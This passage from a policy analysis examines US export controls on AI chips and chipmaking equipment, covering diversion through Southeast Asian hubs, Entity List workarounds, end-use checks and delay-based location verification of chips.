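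TSMC had a customer with a real business and a design file that did not mention Huawei. A foundry can examine the design, but nothing in it shows who will finally use the chip. BIS responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), often called the foundry due-diligence rule, which it published on 16 January 2025. Under this rule, foundries have to presume that any logic chip made with a process of about 16 nanometers or finer is a restricted data-center chip. They can then overcome the presumption in one of three ways:

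- BIS has approved the designer, or the designer meets the conditions for "authorized" status.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and confirms that it has few enough transistors.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved confirms the transistor count.

The limit was initially 30 billion transistors for the finished chip, while an H100 has 80 billion. This is a better test than an end-user statement because the foundry or packager can count the transistors itself. The packager's count matters because a designer could order dies with 20 billion transistors each and then have two joined into a chip with 40 billion.

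Under the November 2026 rule, unapproved designers can no longer use the transistor routes if they are based in, or have their ultimate parent in, one of the countries on three US lists or one of the five countries that now need licenses for AI chips. According to the second National Law Review article, another new provision requires a license for an unapproved designer's restricted chip whatever its destination, so shipping it to a friendly country no longer avoids the requirement. The rule also burdens honest companies. For example, a Singaporean start-up that designs a phone chip with 10 billion transistors, clearly not an H100, now generally needs to be approved or authorized before a foundry can treat the chip as unrestricted.

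### A restricted customer and a Korean subsidiary

BIS's penalty against Applied Materials shows how a company can get a machine to a barred customer by assembling it in another country. BIS describes the machines as ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. In 2020, BIS added the Chinese company that had been buying them to the Entity List. During 2021 and 2022, Applied Materials sent the machines to its South Korean subsidiary for assembly, and they then went to the same customer without a license. BIS did not name the customer, but Reuters had identified it as SMIC, China's largest chip foundry.

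Unlike the remote user in China, the customer received the goods, so this was legally a re-export. But a customs officer would have learned little by inspecting the machines, because the license requirement depended on who the buyer was. The American company shipped equipment to its own factory in Korea, and its Korean subsidiary then shipped it to an existing customer. The parent had records of both shipments, which may be why BIS also required several audits of the company's export compliance and annual certifications.

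Companies that assemble products abroad can also misjudge whether the American content is low enough to fall outside US rules. In February 2026 BIS fined the thermal-camera maker Teledyne FLIR $1 million in a settlement involving miscalculated *de minimis* content and unlicensed exports related to China, according to Crowell & Moring.

The $252 million penalty was twice the value of the machines and the largest the law allowed. Whether it would deter another company depends on the chance of being caught. If a company earns 30 cents of profit on each dollar of illegal sales and is fined two dollars for each dollar of sales that BIS discovers, it breaks even when BIS discovers 15 percent of the sales. A company that thinks its chance of being caught is lower than that would still expect to profit. This calculation leaves out legal costs, damage to the company's reputation and possible criminal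 charges, which may well matter more than the fine to a large listed company.

### Know-how

Information is the hardest thing to control because customs officers have nothing to inspect. A controlled drawing can leave a hub as an email attachment, as a file on a shared drive, or in the memory of a visitor who has seen it on a screen. A. Q. Khan's business began with copied designs. The drawings his network later gave the Scomi factory were more sensitive than any of the parts the factory made from them.

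Staff can also carry know-how by changing jobs, and no export license covers an experienced person's general knowledge of how to run a chip factory. Liang Mong-song, a former senior research manager at TSMC who later worked for Samsung, joined SMIC in 2017 as co-chief executive. SMIC began mass production of 14-nanometer chips two years later. It's impossible to say how much he contributed to this, since SMIC also had many other engineers and bought a lot of foreign equipment.

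US law goes further than most in trying to cover people. Showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". If a laboratory in Singapore lets a Chinese researcher study drawings subject to US rules, that can count as a re-export to China even if both stay in Singapore. In October 2022 BIS also required American citizens and residents to get a license before helping factories in China make certain advanced chips, wherever the equipment came from. American chip-equipment makers withdrew staff from Chinese plants within days.

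Some hubs control electronic transfers of technology, but fewer control showing it to someone in person. Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act covers sending listed technology abroad electronically and making it accessible to someone abroad. Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act also treats sending listed technology electronically as an export. Hong Kong's licensing rules have traditionally applied to goods and documents that someone physically carries or ships. A separate Hong Kong law bans providing services that help to develop weapons of mass destruction, but it would not cover a file describing how to make an AI chip. In all three places, showing a drawing to a foreign visitor is much harder to treat as an export than emailing it.

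Joint research is particularly hard to control because universities exist to share knowledge. Control regimes generally exempt basic scientific research and anything already published, so two scientists in different countries can write a paper about laser physics without a license. The exemption does not cover unpublished details of how to build a listed laser, which one scientist might send the other while working on the paper. Only the scientists are likely to notice when they have crossed that line. A university can limit access to controlled files and log who opens them. An investigator could then see that a visitor had downloaded 300 drawings the week before going home, but not what the visitor had learned from a year of conversations.

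Know-how is usually most useful to someone who also has the equipment. Even with Khan's designs, Pakistan had to buy components abroad, and those purchases left invoices and shipping papers. A customer who rents AI chips needs only an account and people who know how to train a model, because the data center supplies the equipment.

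## Do pressure and cooperation close a haven?

The new controls on rented computing power and made-to-order chips apply worldwide, but in the same 2026 rule BIS singled out five countries and told its licensing officers to consider how well each government enforces export controls. Supplier states have tried before to change how hubs behave, by blacklisting companies, threatening governments and offering easier trade to those that cooperated. These older attempts are better evidence than the 2026 rule because there has been time to see what followed.

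### A license for every buyer in a country

BIS cited a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" to justify the license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser, according to law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

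BIS decides each license application case by case. It considers US security and foreign policy, the effectiveness of the destination's export controls and its government's cooperation with BIS on enforcement, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A Malaysian company's chance of getting a license therefore depends partly on what Malaysian customs officers do. This gives the company a reason to lobby for better enforcement at home, but an honest buyer can also lose an order because of its government's failings.

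The exception for buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States depends on monthly reports from the seller. Each report must list the parties and their ultimate parents, any additional end users, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS could use the reports to count the chips each American group has in Malaysia. The reports need not include serial numbers, so they would not help identify a particular chip that turned up in Shanghai.

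The exception probably covers a large part of the trade. Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said Western companies dominate the country's largest cloud data centers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The license requirement falls mostly on local operators and non-American foreign firms, which now have to compete with American companies that can buy the same chips without waiting for a license.

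A smuggler might also be able to use the exception. Alan Hsu bought Nvidia chips through Hao Global, a dormant company in Texas. A smuggler with a similar company could open a Malaysian subsidiary, which would appear to qualify. The seller would have to name the subsidiary in the monthly report, so BIS could notice that a company with no history was buying millions of dollars of servers, but only after the sale.

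For the exporter, the main cost is delay. If a seller has to finance a $50 million order for two extra months at 10 percent interest, the delay costs

50,000,000 × 0.10 × 2/12 ≈ $833,000,

or less than 2 percent of the price. Losing the customer to a supplier that doesn't need an American license would cost much more.

The cost to Malaysia also looks modest. The Malaysian bank CIMB considered a worst case in which data centers face six months of disruption and developers postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction. It estimated that this would cut 2027 growth by 0.19 percentage points. Malaysia's annual output is roughly 2 trillion ringgit, so the loss would be about 4 billion ringgit, or $1 billion. The economy grew by 5.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026.

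### Why these five countries?

The rule does not set out evidence for each country, a fair criticism made by Bureaucracy Times, a little-known outlet, in *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026). The public cases make it easy to guess why BIS chose Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. In Indonesia, officials raided a Megaspeed subsidiary in 2026 after a request from the FBI and found unused server racks with no AI chips, according to Ang (2026) in Fortune, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*.

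The license requirement for advanced chips sold to Brazil is harder to explain. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests that the most likely reason is a large data center that TikTok, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, plans to build at the port of Pecém, in the northeast. But sellers already needed a license to send ByteDance advanced chips anywhere in the world, because its headquarters are in China. If a Brazilian developer bought the chips and rented them to ByteDance, the new data-center rule would apply. Requiring licenses for sales to every other buyer in Brazil would add little to either control.

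According to Tribuna do Paraná's *EUA impõem restrições à venda de chips avançados para o Brasil*, Brazilian economist Igor Lucena calls the license requirement possibly one of the harshest sanctions the United States has imposed on Brazil. He attributes it to American anger over Brazil's regulation of big technology companies and President Lula's criticism of Washington, but offers no direct evidence. "Sanction" is also a strong word for a requirement under which BIS may often grant licenses, although Brazil can't make comparable chips. The day after BIS released the rule, The Rio Times' *US Rule Targets AI Chip Shipments to Brazil* (2026) had no statement from Brazil's government.

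BIS also requires licenses to send chips to countries on two older American lists, one for national-security concerns and one for missile concerns, but A&O Shearman reports that it presumes it will approve those applications. Laos has long been on the national-security list, so an application to send chips there should start with a better chance than one for Singapore, despite Singapore's high score on the Peddling Peril Index. BIS may reason that few people are trying to send AI chips through Laos, and that it would still see the buyer's name on the application. But a government deciding whether to spend money on enforcement would conclude that Washington responds mainly to the amount of diversion.

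### What the hub governments have done so far

Under the rule, the Commerce Department will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion and consider restricting imports from them, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. It may also restrict exports of other chips to such a country or lower its standing in the American control system, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *EUA restringem exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026).

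American import restrictions would matter far more to Malaysia than the license. Malaysia sold more than $50 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, over a tenth of its economic output, while CIMB's worst case for the license is a loss of about $1 billion. But many of those exports are electronics that American companies need, so restricting them would also hurt American manufacturers. Malaysian officials may reasonably doubt that Washington would restrict more than a few products.

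Thailand responded most directly. Its vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country did not want to be a transshipment hub for American goods going to China and would look more closely at data centers. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies about its effects. *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, an account from the news aggregator Head Topics, reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, expected some loss of transshipment but thought the country could manage it, and was more concerned about chips that Singaporean companies use themselves. A Singaporean minister met the head of BIS on 17 November, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access".

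Malaysia has gone further than its own law required. By late November 2026 the government had promised to tell data-center operators not to host, lease space to or serve the companies that BIS had just added to the American Entity List, although it disputed that all three of the supposedly Malaysian firms were Malaysian.

Malaysia still presents the investigation as its own. Officials will use Malaysian law and the available evidence to review whether traders re-exported chips illegally, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*. Opposition politicians are already uneasy about a trade agreement with the United States that includes a clause on aligning Malaysia with American export controls. One asked whether Malaysia would have to sanction China, its largest trading partner, if the United States did.

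Malaysia also lacks basic information. On 1 December the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips", and asked the United States for a list of buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. The permits that Malaysia introduced in 2025 cover chips leaving or passing through the country, so they don't give the government a list of importers.

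BIS will soon have much of this list, because the monthly reports will list American buyers and license applications will list most of the others. US law keeps license information confidential unless the government decides that releasing it is in the national interest, a decision it could easily make here. Sharing the names would take BIS very little effort and would let Malaysian customs officers compare an exporter's declaration with the company's own imports. It wouldn't help with chips that arrived before November 2026, which BIS would have to trace through the sellers' old records.

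### New names for listed companies

Most of the pressure on hubs has been on individual companies, through the Entity List. An entry requires little from BIS and doesn't restrict the rest of the country's trade, but it is easy to get around. In Hong Kong, someone can register a new company online for a few hundred dollars, and a supplier that searches the Entity List for the new company's name will find nothing.

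In Dubai, BIS restricted a procurement network's companies only after investigators had identified names the network was already using. In June 2006 it barred unlicensed exports to Mayrow General Trading, a firm it linked to parts for roadside bombs in Iraq, and to several related names. It added more names three months later, and in September 2008 it put another 75 companies and people on the Entity List over the same network.

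In June 2024 BIS tried listing addresses instead of companies. It added eight in Hong Kong to the Entity List because so many front companies had used them, and a seller now needs a license to supply any company there. A smuggler can rent another address, but that takes more time and money than inventing a company name. The listing also makes it harder to supply an honest company that uses the same office-services firm.

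BIS responded next with the Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025. It covered any company in which listed parties together owned 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly (Federal Register, 2025). If one listed company owned 30 percent of a Singapore distributor and another owned 25 percent, their combined 55 percent meant the distributor was restricted too. A distributor whose only listed owner held 49 percent was not restricted under the rule.

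Before the rule, BIS treated a subsidiary as legally distinct from its listed parent, so a seller could often supply the subsidiary without a license. The law firm note *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year*, from Cassidy Levy Kent, calls this a loophole that let foreign companies avoid the restrictions. It says the rule brought BIS into line with the US Treasury, which already used a 50 percent test for its sanctions.

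The rule would have worked better against subsidiaries than against front companies. Its ownership test can catch a subsidiary whose shares a listed company owns, but not a new company owned by a manager's cousin, because the listed firm's recorded share is zero. The rule also did nothing about independent dealers. Kharon, which sells ownership data and so benefits from rules like this one, reports that a firm called Haucore supplied a laser diode in 2021 to an institute of China's nuclear weapons academy, which BIS had already listed.

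The burden on exporters is hard to measure. According to Thomson Reuters, BIS estimated that suspending the rule for a year would save about 245 license applications, a small number for an agency that handles tens of thousands a year. Checking who owns each customer is a larger burden. An exporter with 2,000 foreign customers would have to do this for all of them, and many countries don't publish ownership information.

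The rule was in force for only six weeks. BIS suspended it on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* says that the controls then generally covered only the listed parties themselves again. The suspension reopened the old gap for at least a year, and anyone setting up a subsidiary to buy restricted goods knew when it was due to close.

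The suspension was due to end in November 2026 unless BIS extended it, and it is unclear whether BIS did. On 23 November BIS listed Megaspeed and four of its subsidiaries by name. BIS would have had little need to name majority-owned subsidiaries if the rule were back in force, although naming them also saves exporters from tracing the ownership, so the listing is only weak evidence that the suspension continues.

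### Threats, and the laws that followed

The United States had threatened to treat a whole country as a diversion risk long before 2026. In February 2007 BIS proposed a new category of countries, "destinations of diversion concern". Exports to these countries would have needed more licenses. BIS named no countries, but people in the trade generally assumed the main target was the United Arab Emirates. That August the UAE adopted its first general export-control law, which covered re-exports as well as exports. BIS never put the new category into effect.

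This is the clearest case of a threat followed by a law. The proposal cost American exporters nothing because BIS never applied it, and the UAE had a lot of trade to lose. But enforcement was slow, and the UAE did not set up the committee that runs the control system until 2009. In June 2010 it announced that it had closed about 40 companies involved in supplying Iran. The UN Security Council had adopted tougher sanctions on Iran that month, which gave the UAE another reason to act.

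The US Congress revived the idea in the Iran sanctions act of July 2010. The act told the president to designate any country whose government allowed substantial diversion of sensitive goods to Iran, even if that government only had reason to know about it. Exporters would then need licenses to send those goods to the country, and officials would refuse them by default. The president could delay the designation for a year if the government was strengthening its controls.

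No president designated a country in the decade that followed. Governments may have tightened their controls to avoid designation, or they may have ignored the threat because they thought the United States wouldn't risk a quarrel with a useful partner. Officials in the UAE had reason to think so, since their country was buying American weapons and hosting American forces.

Malaysia's parliament passed the Strategic Trade Act in April 2010, days before the prime minister, Najib Razak, met President Obama at a nuclear security summit in Washington. The American act became law three months later, so it can't have been the direct cause, though Congress had been debating it for months. The meeting and the embarrassment of the Khan affair are at least as likely to explain the timing.

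Malaysia based its control list on the EU's, which gave it a detailed technical list without having to write one, but it also inherited the EU list's gap on AI chips. Enforcement was slow to follow, as the Glocom case showed. Without the act, though, officials would have had no licensing system to extend to chips in 2025.

Pressure has also improved enforcement in countries that already had good laws. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, illegally sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled machines for shaping submarine propellers. Japan was a full member of the Western embargo committee. After the sale became public in 1987, Japan increased its penalties and hired more licensing staff. The U.S. Congress barred Toshiba Machine's products for three years. The pressure was unusually strong because Japan sold a great deal to the United States and depended on it for defense.

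### Easier trade in return for controls

The embargo committee CoCom coordinated Western controls on sales to the Soviet bloc from about 1950 to 1994. Countries outside it, including neutral Sweden, Switzerland, Austria and Finland, could buy Western computers and had no duty to CoCom to keep them from going east. In 1983 Richard Müller, a West German dealer, bought American VAX computers through a company in South Africa and shipped them toward the Soviet Union through West Germany and Sweden. Customs officers in those two countries seized most of them.

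From 1985, American law let exporters ship to a country outside CoCom on the same easy terms as to members if that country controlled its own exports about as strictly as members did. A government could qualify through its own laws without joining a Western committee, which was important to neutral states. The United States eventually gave this "cooperating" status to Austria, Finland, Ireland, New Zealand, Sweden, Switzerland and Hong Kong.

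The bargain gave companies in those countries a direct interest in their government's controls, since losing the status would have delayed their purchases. It is hard to say how much diversion it prevented, because the Soviet Union collapsed soon afterward and most of the demand disappeared. In most places the habit of controlling exports outlasted the embargo, and six of the seven joined the Wassenaar Arrangement when it began.

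Hong Kong is the exception, and it shows that a reward's effect depends on the government that accepted it, which can change. Hong Kong was a British territory when it received the status, and it kept separate and easier treatment after returning to China in 1997. The United States ended this treatment in 2020, saying Hong Kong was no longer sufficiently independent of Beijing. Two decades of easy access did not stop Hong Kong from becoming the largest source of Western processors for Russia after 2022.

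The newest reward went to the UAE in July 2026, when the United States published a rule titled "Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates". The rule exempts preapproved companies from the license requirement for AI chips, and BIS presumes that it will approve other license applications for the UAE, according to A&O Shearman.

The UAE ranks only four places above Malaysia on the Peddling Peril Index. The scores are a few years old, but they don't show a difference in export controls that would explain such different treatment, which is probably due to political relations. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States agreed on a large AI data-center project in Abu Dhabi, and the UAE promised to align its security rules more closely with American ones.

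Approving a small number of large buyers lets American officials concentrate their inspections on them, and an approved company with billions of dollars of chips on order has a strong reason not to be caught diverting any. G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested in it in 2024. But that was one firm's response to one deal, and rewarding the whole country might weaken its government's incentive to police everyone else, including the traders who supply Russia.

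Singapore's government could reasonably ask how to get the same terms. The November rule requires licensing officers to consider a country's enforcement, but it doesn't specify what would take a country off the list. CoCom's partners had a clearer standard, which was to have controls comparable to those of members.

### Does the trade move elsewhere?

Successful pressure on one hub may move the trade to another. To measure this, a researcher needs to know what the neighboring hubs would have traded anyway. Suppose diversion through one country falls from $100 million a month to $20 million, while diversion through its neighbor rises from $10 million to $50 million. If the neighbor's earlier trend would have taken it to only $15 million, then $35 million of the lost $80 million, or 44 percent, has moved there. The other $45 million has stopped or gone somewhere that nobody is measuring.

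Research on ordinary crime suggests that preventing it in one place often doesn't push all of it elsewhere. Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of crime-prevention measures in 2009 and found such displacement in about a quarter of their observations. Nearby areas benefited about as often. But a state buying missile parts will usually keep looking after a setback that might make a burglar give up.

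The Iranian trade gives some support for displacement. In 2008, a year after the UAE passed its law, US prosecutors charged Mayrow and other Dubai firms in an indictment that also named companies in Malaysia. The timing suggests a move to a less watched country, but the indictment shows only that the network operated in both places. It may have used Malaysia as an additional route from early on.

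Trade with Russia gives a better test because the figures are monthly. India's exports of sensitive goods to Russia collapsed in September 2024. Malaysia's were already falling by then, and Thailand's were still far too small to fill the gap the following February. China and Hong Kong could have filled the gap unnoticed, because they sell so much to Russia and their figures are incomplete.

The EU's export ban on Kyrgyzstan is too recent for a similar test. The increases through Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan came before it, although traders may have seen the ban coming.

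The AI chip trade appears so far to have stayed where it was. Malaysian officers were still seizing server shipments about a year after Malaysia made permits compulsory. The alleged shipments through Thailand in April and May 2025 predate the permits, so the permits can't have caused them.

The November rule leaves several possible routes open. Most companies in India, the Philippines and Mexico can still buy AI chips without a license, and C4ADS had already found restricted chips passing through India. The first new routes into Russia after 2022 took two to four months to appear. BIS took eighteen months to replace the limits it dropped in May 2025, although adding one country to an existing list should be much faster.

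Each move to a new country should also make the next one harder to disguise. An order for 1,000 AI servers looks plausible in Johor, where developers are building data centers on a huge scale, but the same order would look more suspicious to a supplier if it came from a country with fewer data centers. This protection is weak in India, which has a large data-center industry, and a smuggler can still divide a big order among several countries.

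## Can controlled hardware be followed after delivery?

If smugglers can keep moving to new countries, a supplier state will want checks that do not depend on each new country's customs service. Its own officers can visit buyers, and it can legally require sellers to find out more about their customers. AI chips may also be able to transmit their location.

### Visits by American officers

An end-use check is a visit by US officials to a foreign buyer. BIS makes some checks before it grants a license, to see whether the buyer is genuine. It makes many more after delivery, to see whether the goods are where they should be. Analysts choose which shipments to check, and export control officers at American embassies and consulates make most of the visits.

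These officers have no police powers abroad. A warehouse owner in Malaysia can refuse to let them in, and the Malaysian government can object to foreign officials investigating on its territory. BIS therefore notifies the host government, the company or both, and arranges the visit with them, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement of Russia* (2026). This notice may give a dishonest buyer time to prepare, as Company-1's brokers allegedly did with their dummy servers.

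The officer then recommends a rating of favorable, unfavorable or unverified. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the buyer would not cooperate or could not be found. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, officers made 676 checks connected with Russia and Belarus. They rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified, so they could not complete a check more than twice as often as they found signs of a violation.

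BIS analysts are supposed to put an unverified buyer on an internal watch list and nominate it for the public Unverified List. Exporters can't use license exceptions to ship to a company on the public list, and they need a signed statement from it before sending goods that are subject to US rules but don't require a license.

Sometimes the host government delays checks. Axelrod (2023), then BIS's head of enforcement, told a House committee that under an October 2022 policy, BIS could put a company on the Entity List if the host government did not schedule a check in good time. The government had 60 days before BIS moved to put the company on the Unverified List, and another 60 before it moved to the Entity List.

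The policy may have worked in China. BIS made 62 post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2022 and 238 the next year, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). But China also lifted its pandemic restrictions in fiscal year 2023, which made visits much easier, so the policy can't explain the whole increase.

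### How many checks BIS can make

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. That is an average of about 25 per country. The report gives no separate figure for Southeast Asia, so it doesn't show whether BIS concentrated its checks on Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

According to the findings in a U.S. Congress bill, only 11 export control officers were stationed abroad as of 2025. Many covered several countries, and dozens of countries had no officer. If those 11 made the 88 percent of checks that the annual report credits to such officers, each made about 147 a year, or nearly three a week, including travel time. But Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, testified in *FY27 BIS Budget* that 25 enforcement officials were stationed overseas. BIS may have hired more officers since the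 bill's count, or the 25 may include staff who don't make checks.

In fiscal year 2024, BIS made 174 post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong, about one for every 10,300 of the nearly 1.8 million U.S. exports sent there that year. Most exports are ordinary goods that nobody needs to inspect, so this ratio is less worrying than the problems auditors found with the checks themselves. Of the 642 checks that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong over five years, 99 were still open in its records. Officers had never carried out 23 of them, and BIS's managers didn't know this until the auditors told them. In another 13 cases, BIS had failed to put buyers with unsatisfactory results on its watch list.

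The Russia audit found similar problems with how analysts chose shipments. They searched millions of records largely by hand, using spreadsheets, and most of the analysts interviewed did not know about or use BIS's main guide to choosing targets. One looked at shipments from the previous 12 months, while another went back five years. An AI server can be in China within weeks of delivery, so a visit years later is useful mainly for gathering evidence for a prosecution.

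Still, BIS could inspect AI servers fairly often. If 50 companies bought most of the AI servers in Malaysia, BIS could visit each company twice a year with 100 checks, about 5 percent of the number it now does worldwide each year.

Kessler told Congress that his enforcement staff had more cases than they could handle. He asked to raise the unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million, which would increase its positions from 299 to 669 and its officials overseas from 25 to 65. More visits would also create more cases to investigate. BIS opened 290 cases on Russia and Belarus in the two years the auditors studied and had closed seven. A case generally takes four to five years.

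Penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But Cadence Design Systems alone accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties in 2025. A front company with a rented office in Kuala Lumpur has much less to lose than Cadence, an American software maker that can pay a fine and wants to stay in business.

### What a seller is supposed to know

Sellers deal with many more buyers than BIS can visit. According to a Senate Banking Committee document on Nvidia's compliance, several US license requirements apply only if the seller knows something about the end user, the end use or the final destination. Under BIS's regulations, knowledge includes being aware of a "high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness if the seller ignored known facts or deliberately avoided learning more, so a salesman who doesn't ask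 where servers are going because he fears the answer may be treated as if he knew.

The regulations don't say how high the probability has to be, and sellers usually judge it one customer at a time. Suppose a distributor has 40 customers in Southeast Asia and thinks each has a 5 percent chance of diverting chips. No single customer comes close to a high probability. But if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the 40 is diverting chips is

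1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87 percent.

The distributor can be nearly sure that it is supplying a smuggler without knowing that any particular sale is illegal. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described something similar to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He accepted that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips to China, but said this happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything.

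BIS tries to reduce this problem by publishing warning signs called red flags. Examples include a buyer with little business background, a product that doesn't fit the buyer's line of work, a freight company named as the final destination, and a buyer who turns down routine installation or servicing. The property firm that prosecutors say ordered Nvidia chips in Florida would have raised at least one of these. A seller who sees a red flag must resolve it before going ahead. Without a red flag or a specific rule to the contrary, the seller can generally take the customer's word.

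A smuggler who has read the list of red flags can avoid them or prepare false papers to answer them. Signed statements are more useful after a diversion, because a false one gives prosecutors proof of deception, as in Singapore's fraud cases.

Sellers can also check on their customers. Nvidia has sent inspectors into the field, called customers to check that their businesses are genuine and shortened its list of approved buyers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*. But its inspectors need permission to enter a customer's building too. Huang told the senators that Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on the "no sell" list after obstruction prevented some inspections. Weeks before the hearing, he had said that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one", as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs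 in Southeast Asia* reports. Both statements could be true if Nvidia counted every installed chip that Megaspeed let it see, but that count would miss any chips that were hidden or not installed, which are the most important ones to trace.

### How a reply limits a chip's distance

Someone can fool an inspector by putting a serial-number sticker on the wrong machine. A secret number stored inside the chip is much harder to move, and inspectors can also use it to check the chip's location remotely.

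The method needs a server at a known place. The server sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip uses its secret key to produce a digital signature of the number and sends the signature back. The server then uses a matching public key to confirm that the reply came from that chip. Because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old reply.

The server also times the exchange. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no farther away than

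200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometers.

The chip is probably much closer, because cables don't run in straight lines and network equipment adds delays. The time that the chip takes to compute its signature counts too, and each millisecond of it adds 100 kilometers to the limit. (Radio signals travel through air about 50 percent faster than light in fiber, so a very cautious regulator would use 1,500 kilometers.)

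Timing a chip's reply to a server is a useful test of where the chip is because the reply can't arrive faster than the signal can travel. A smuggler can easily disguise an internet address, but a message from Singapore to Shenzhen and back must cover about 5,200 kilometers, which takes at least 26 milliseconds in fiber. If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip is not in Shenzhen.

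The reply time needed to rule out China depends on how far the server is from the Chinese border. A 10-millisecond reply to a server in Bangkok would not quite be enough, because it limits the chip's distance to 1,000 kilometers and the southern tip of Yunnan province is only a little over 800 kilometers away. A 5-millisecond reply would be enough, because it limits the distance to 500 kilometers. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometers from the border, so a server there would need a reply in under 2 milliseconds. Servers in several cities narrow the area further, since the chip has to be within range of all of them.

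A slow reply is weak evidence of where a chip is. A chip in Johor on a congested network may take 40 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, just as a chip in China might. A chip that doesn't reply could be in Shenzhen, in a repair shop or in a building that keeps its computers off the internet for security. Smugglers can avoid the check by leaving the chip disconnected. Anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could also defeat the check by using another computer near the server to reply in the chip's place.

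A regulator would therefore have to follow up on missed reports. If a million chips abroad had to report every month and 1 percent failed to do so for harmless reasons, BIS would have 10,000 missed reports to explain each month, while its officers make about 1,840 visits a year. Most would need only an email, and BIS could concentrate on sites where hundreds of chips stopped reporting at once.

Requiring chips to report their location could reveal diversion much sooner than current checks do. Company-1 allegedly sent servers to China in April and May 2025, and the Commerce Department inspected the company that December. If each chip had been required to report within 60 days of delivery, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have had a reason to investigate by about July.

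Even a perfect location check doesn't show who is using the chip. A chip in Johor that a Shanghai company rents would pass. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) also points out this limit. To find the user, someone would still need the data center's customer records.

### Nvidia's software

In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built software that could estimate which country a chip was operating in. The software based its estimate on how long the chip took to communicate with Nvidia's servers, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), which cites Reuters. Nvidia made the software generally available in May 2026 under the name Fleet Intelligence. Customers install it themselves, and it also reports temperature, power consumption and how busy each chip is.

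Nvidia's software for monitoring where its GPUs are running was optional at first. Jacobs argued in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it would do little against smuggling because operators could decline to use it. Nvidia has since made it a condition of doing business for some customers. In early November 2026, news broke that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enroll to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out AI computing, outside the United States.

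More than 100,000 data-center chips already use the software, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Megaspeed alone had reportedly imported more than that by late 2025, so the software covers a small share of what Nvidia has sold. Nvidia has not announced a deadline or a penalty for customers who refuse, though it could presumably stop supplying them.

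The software is also weaker for older chips. It can confirm cryptographically that a Blackwell or newer chip is genuine, but TecnoAndroid does not list this feature for the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Many of the chips in the public smuggling cases are H100s, for which Nvidia may be relying on a report from software that the customer controls.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make some form of tracking compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton and a bipartisan group of lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to add it to the annual defense authorization act, according to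 Eastland's Bloomberg article *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass the defense act, which it has done every year for half a century.

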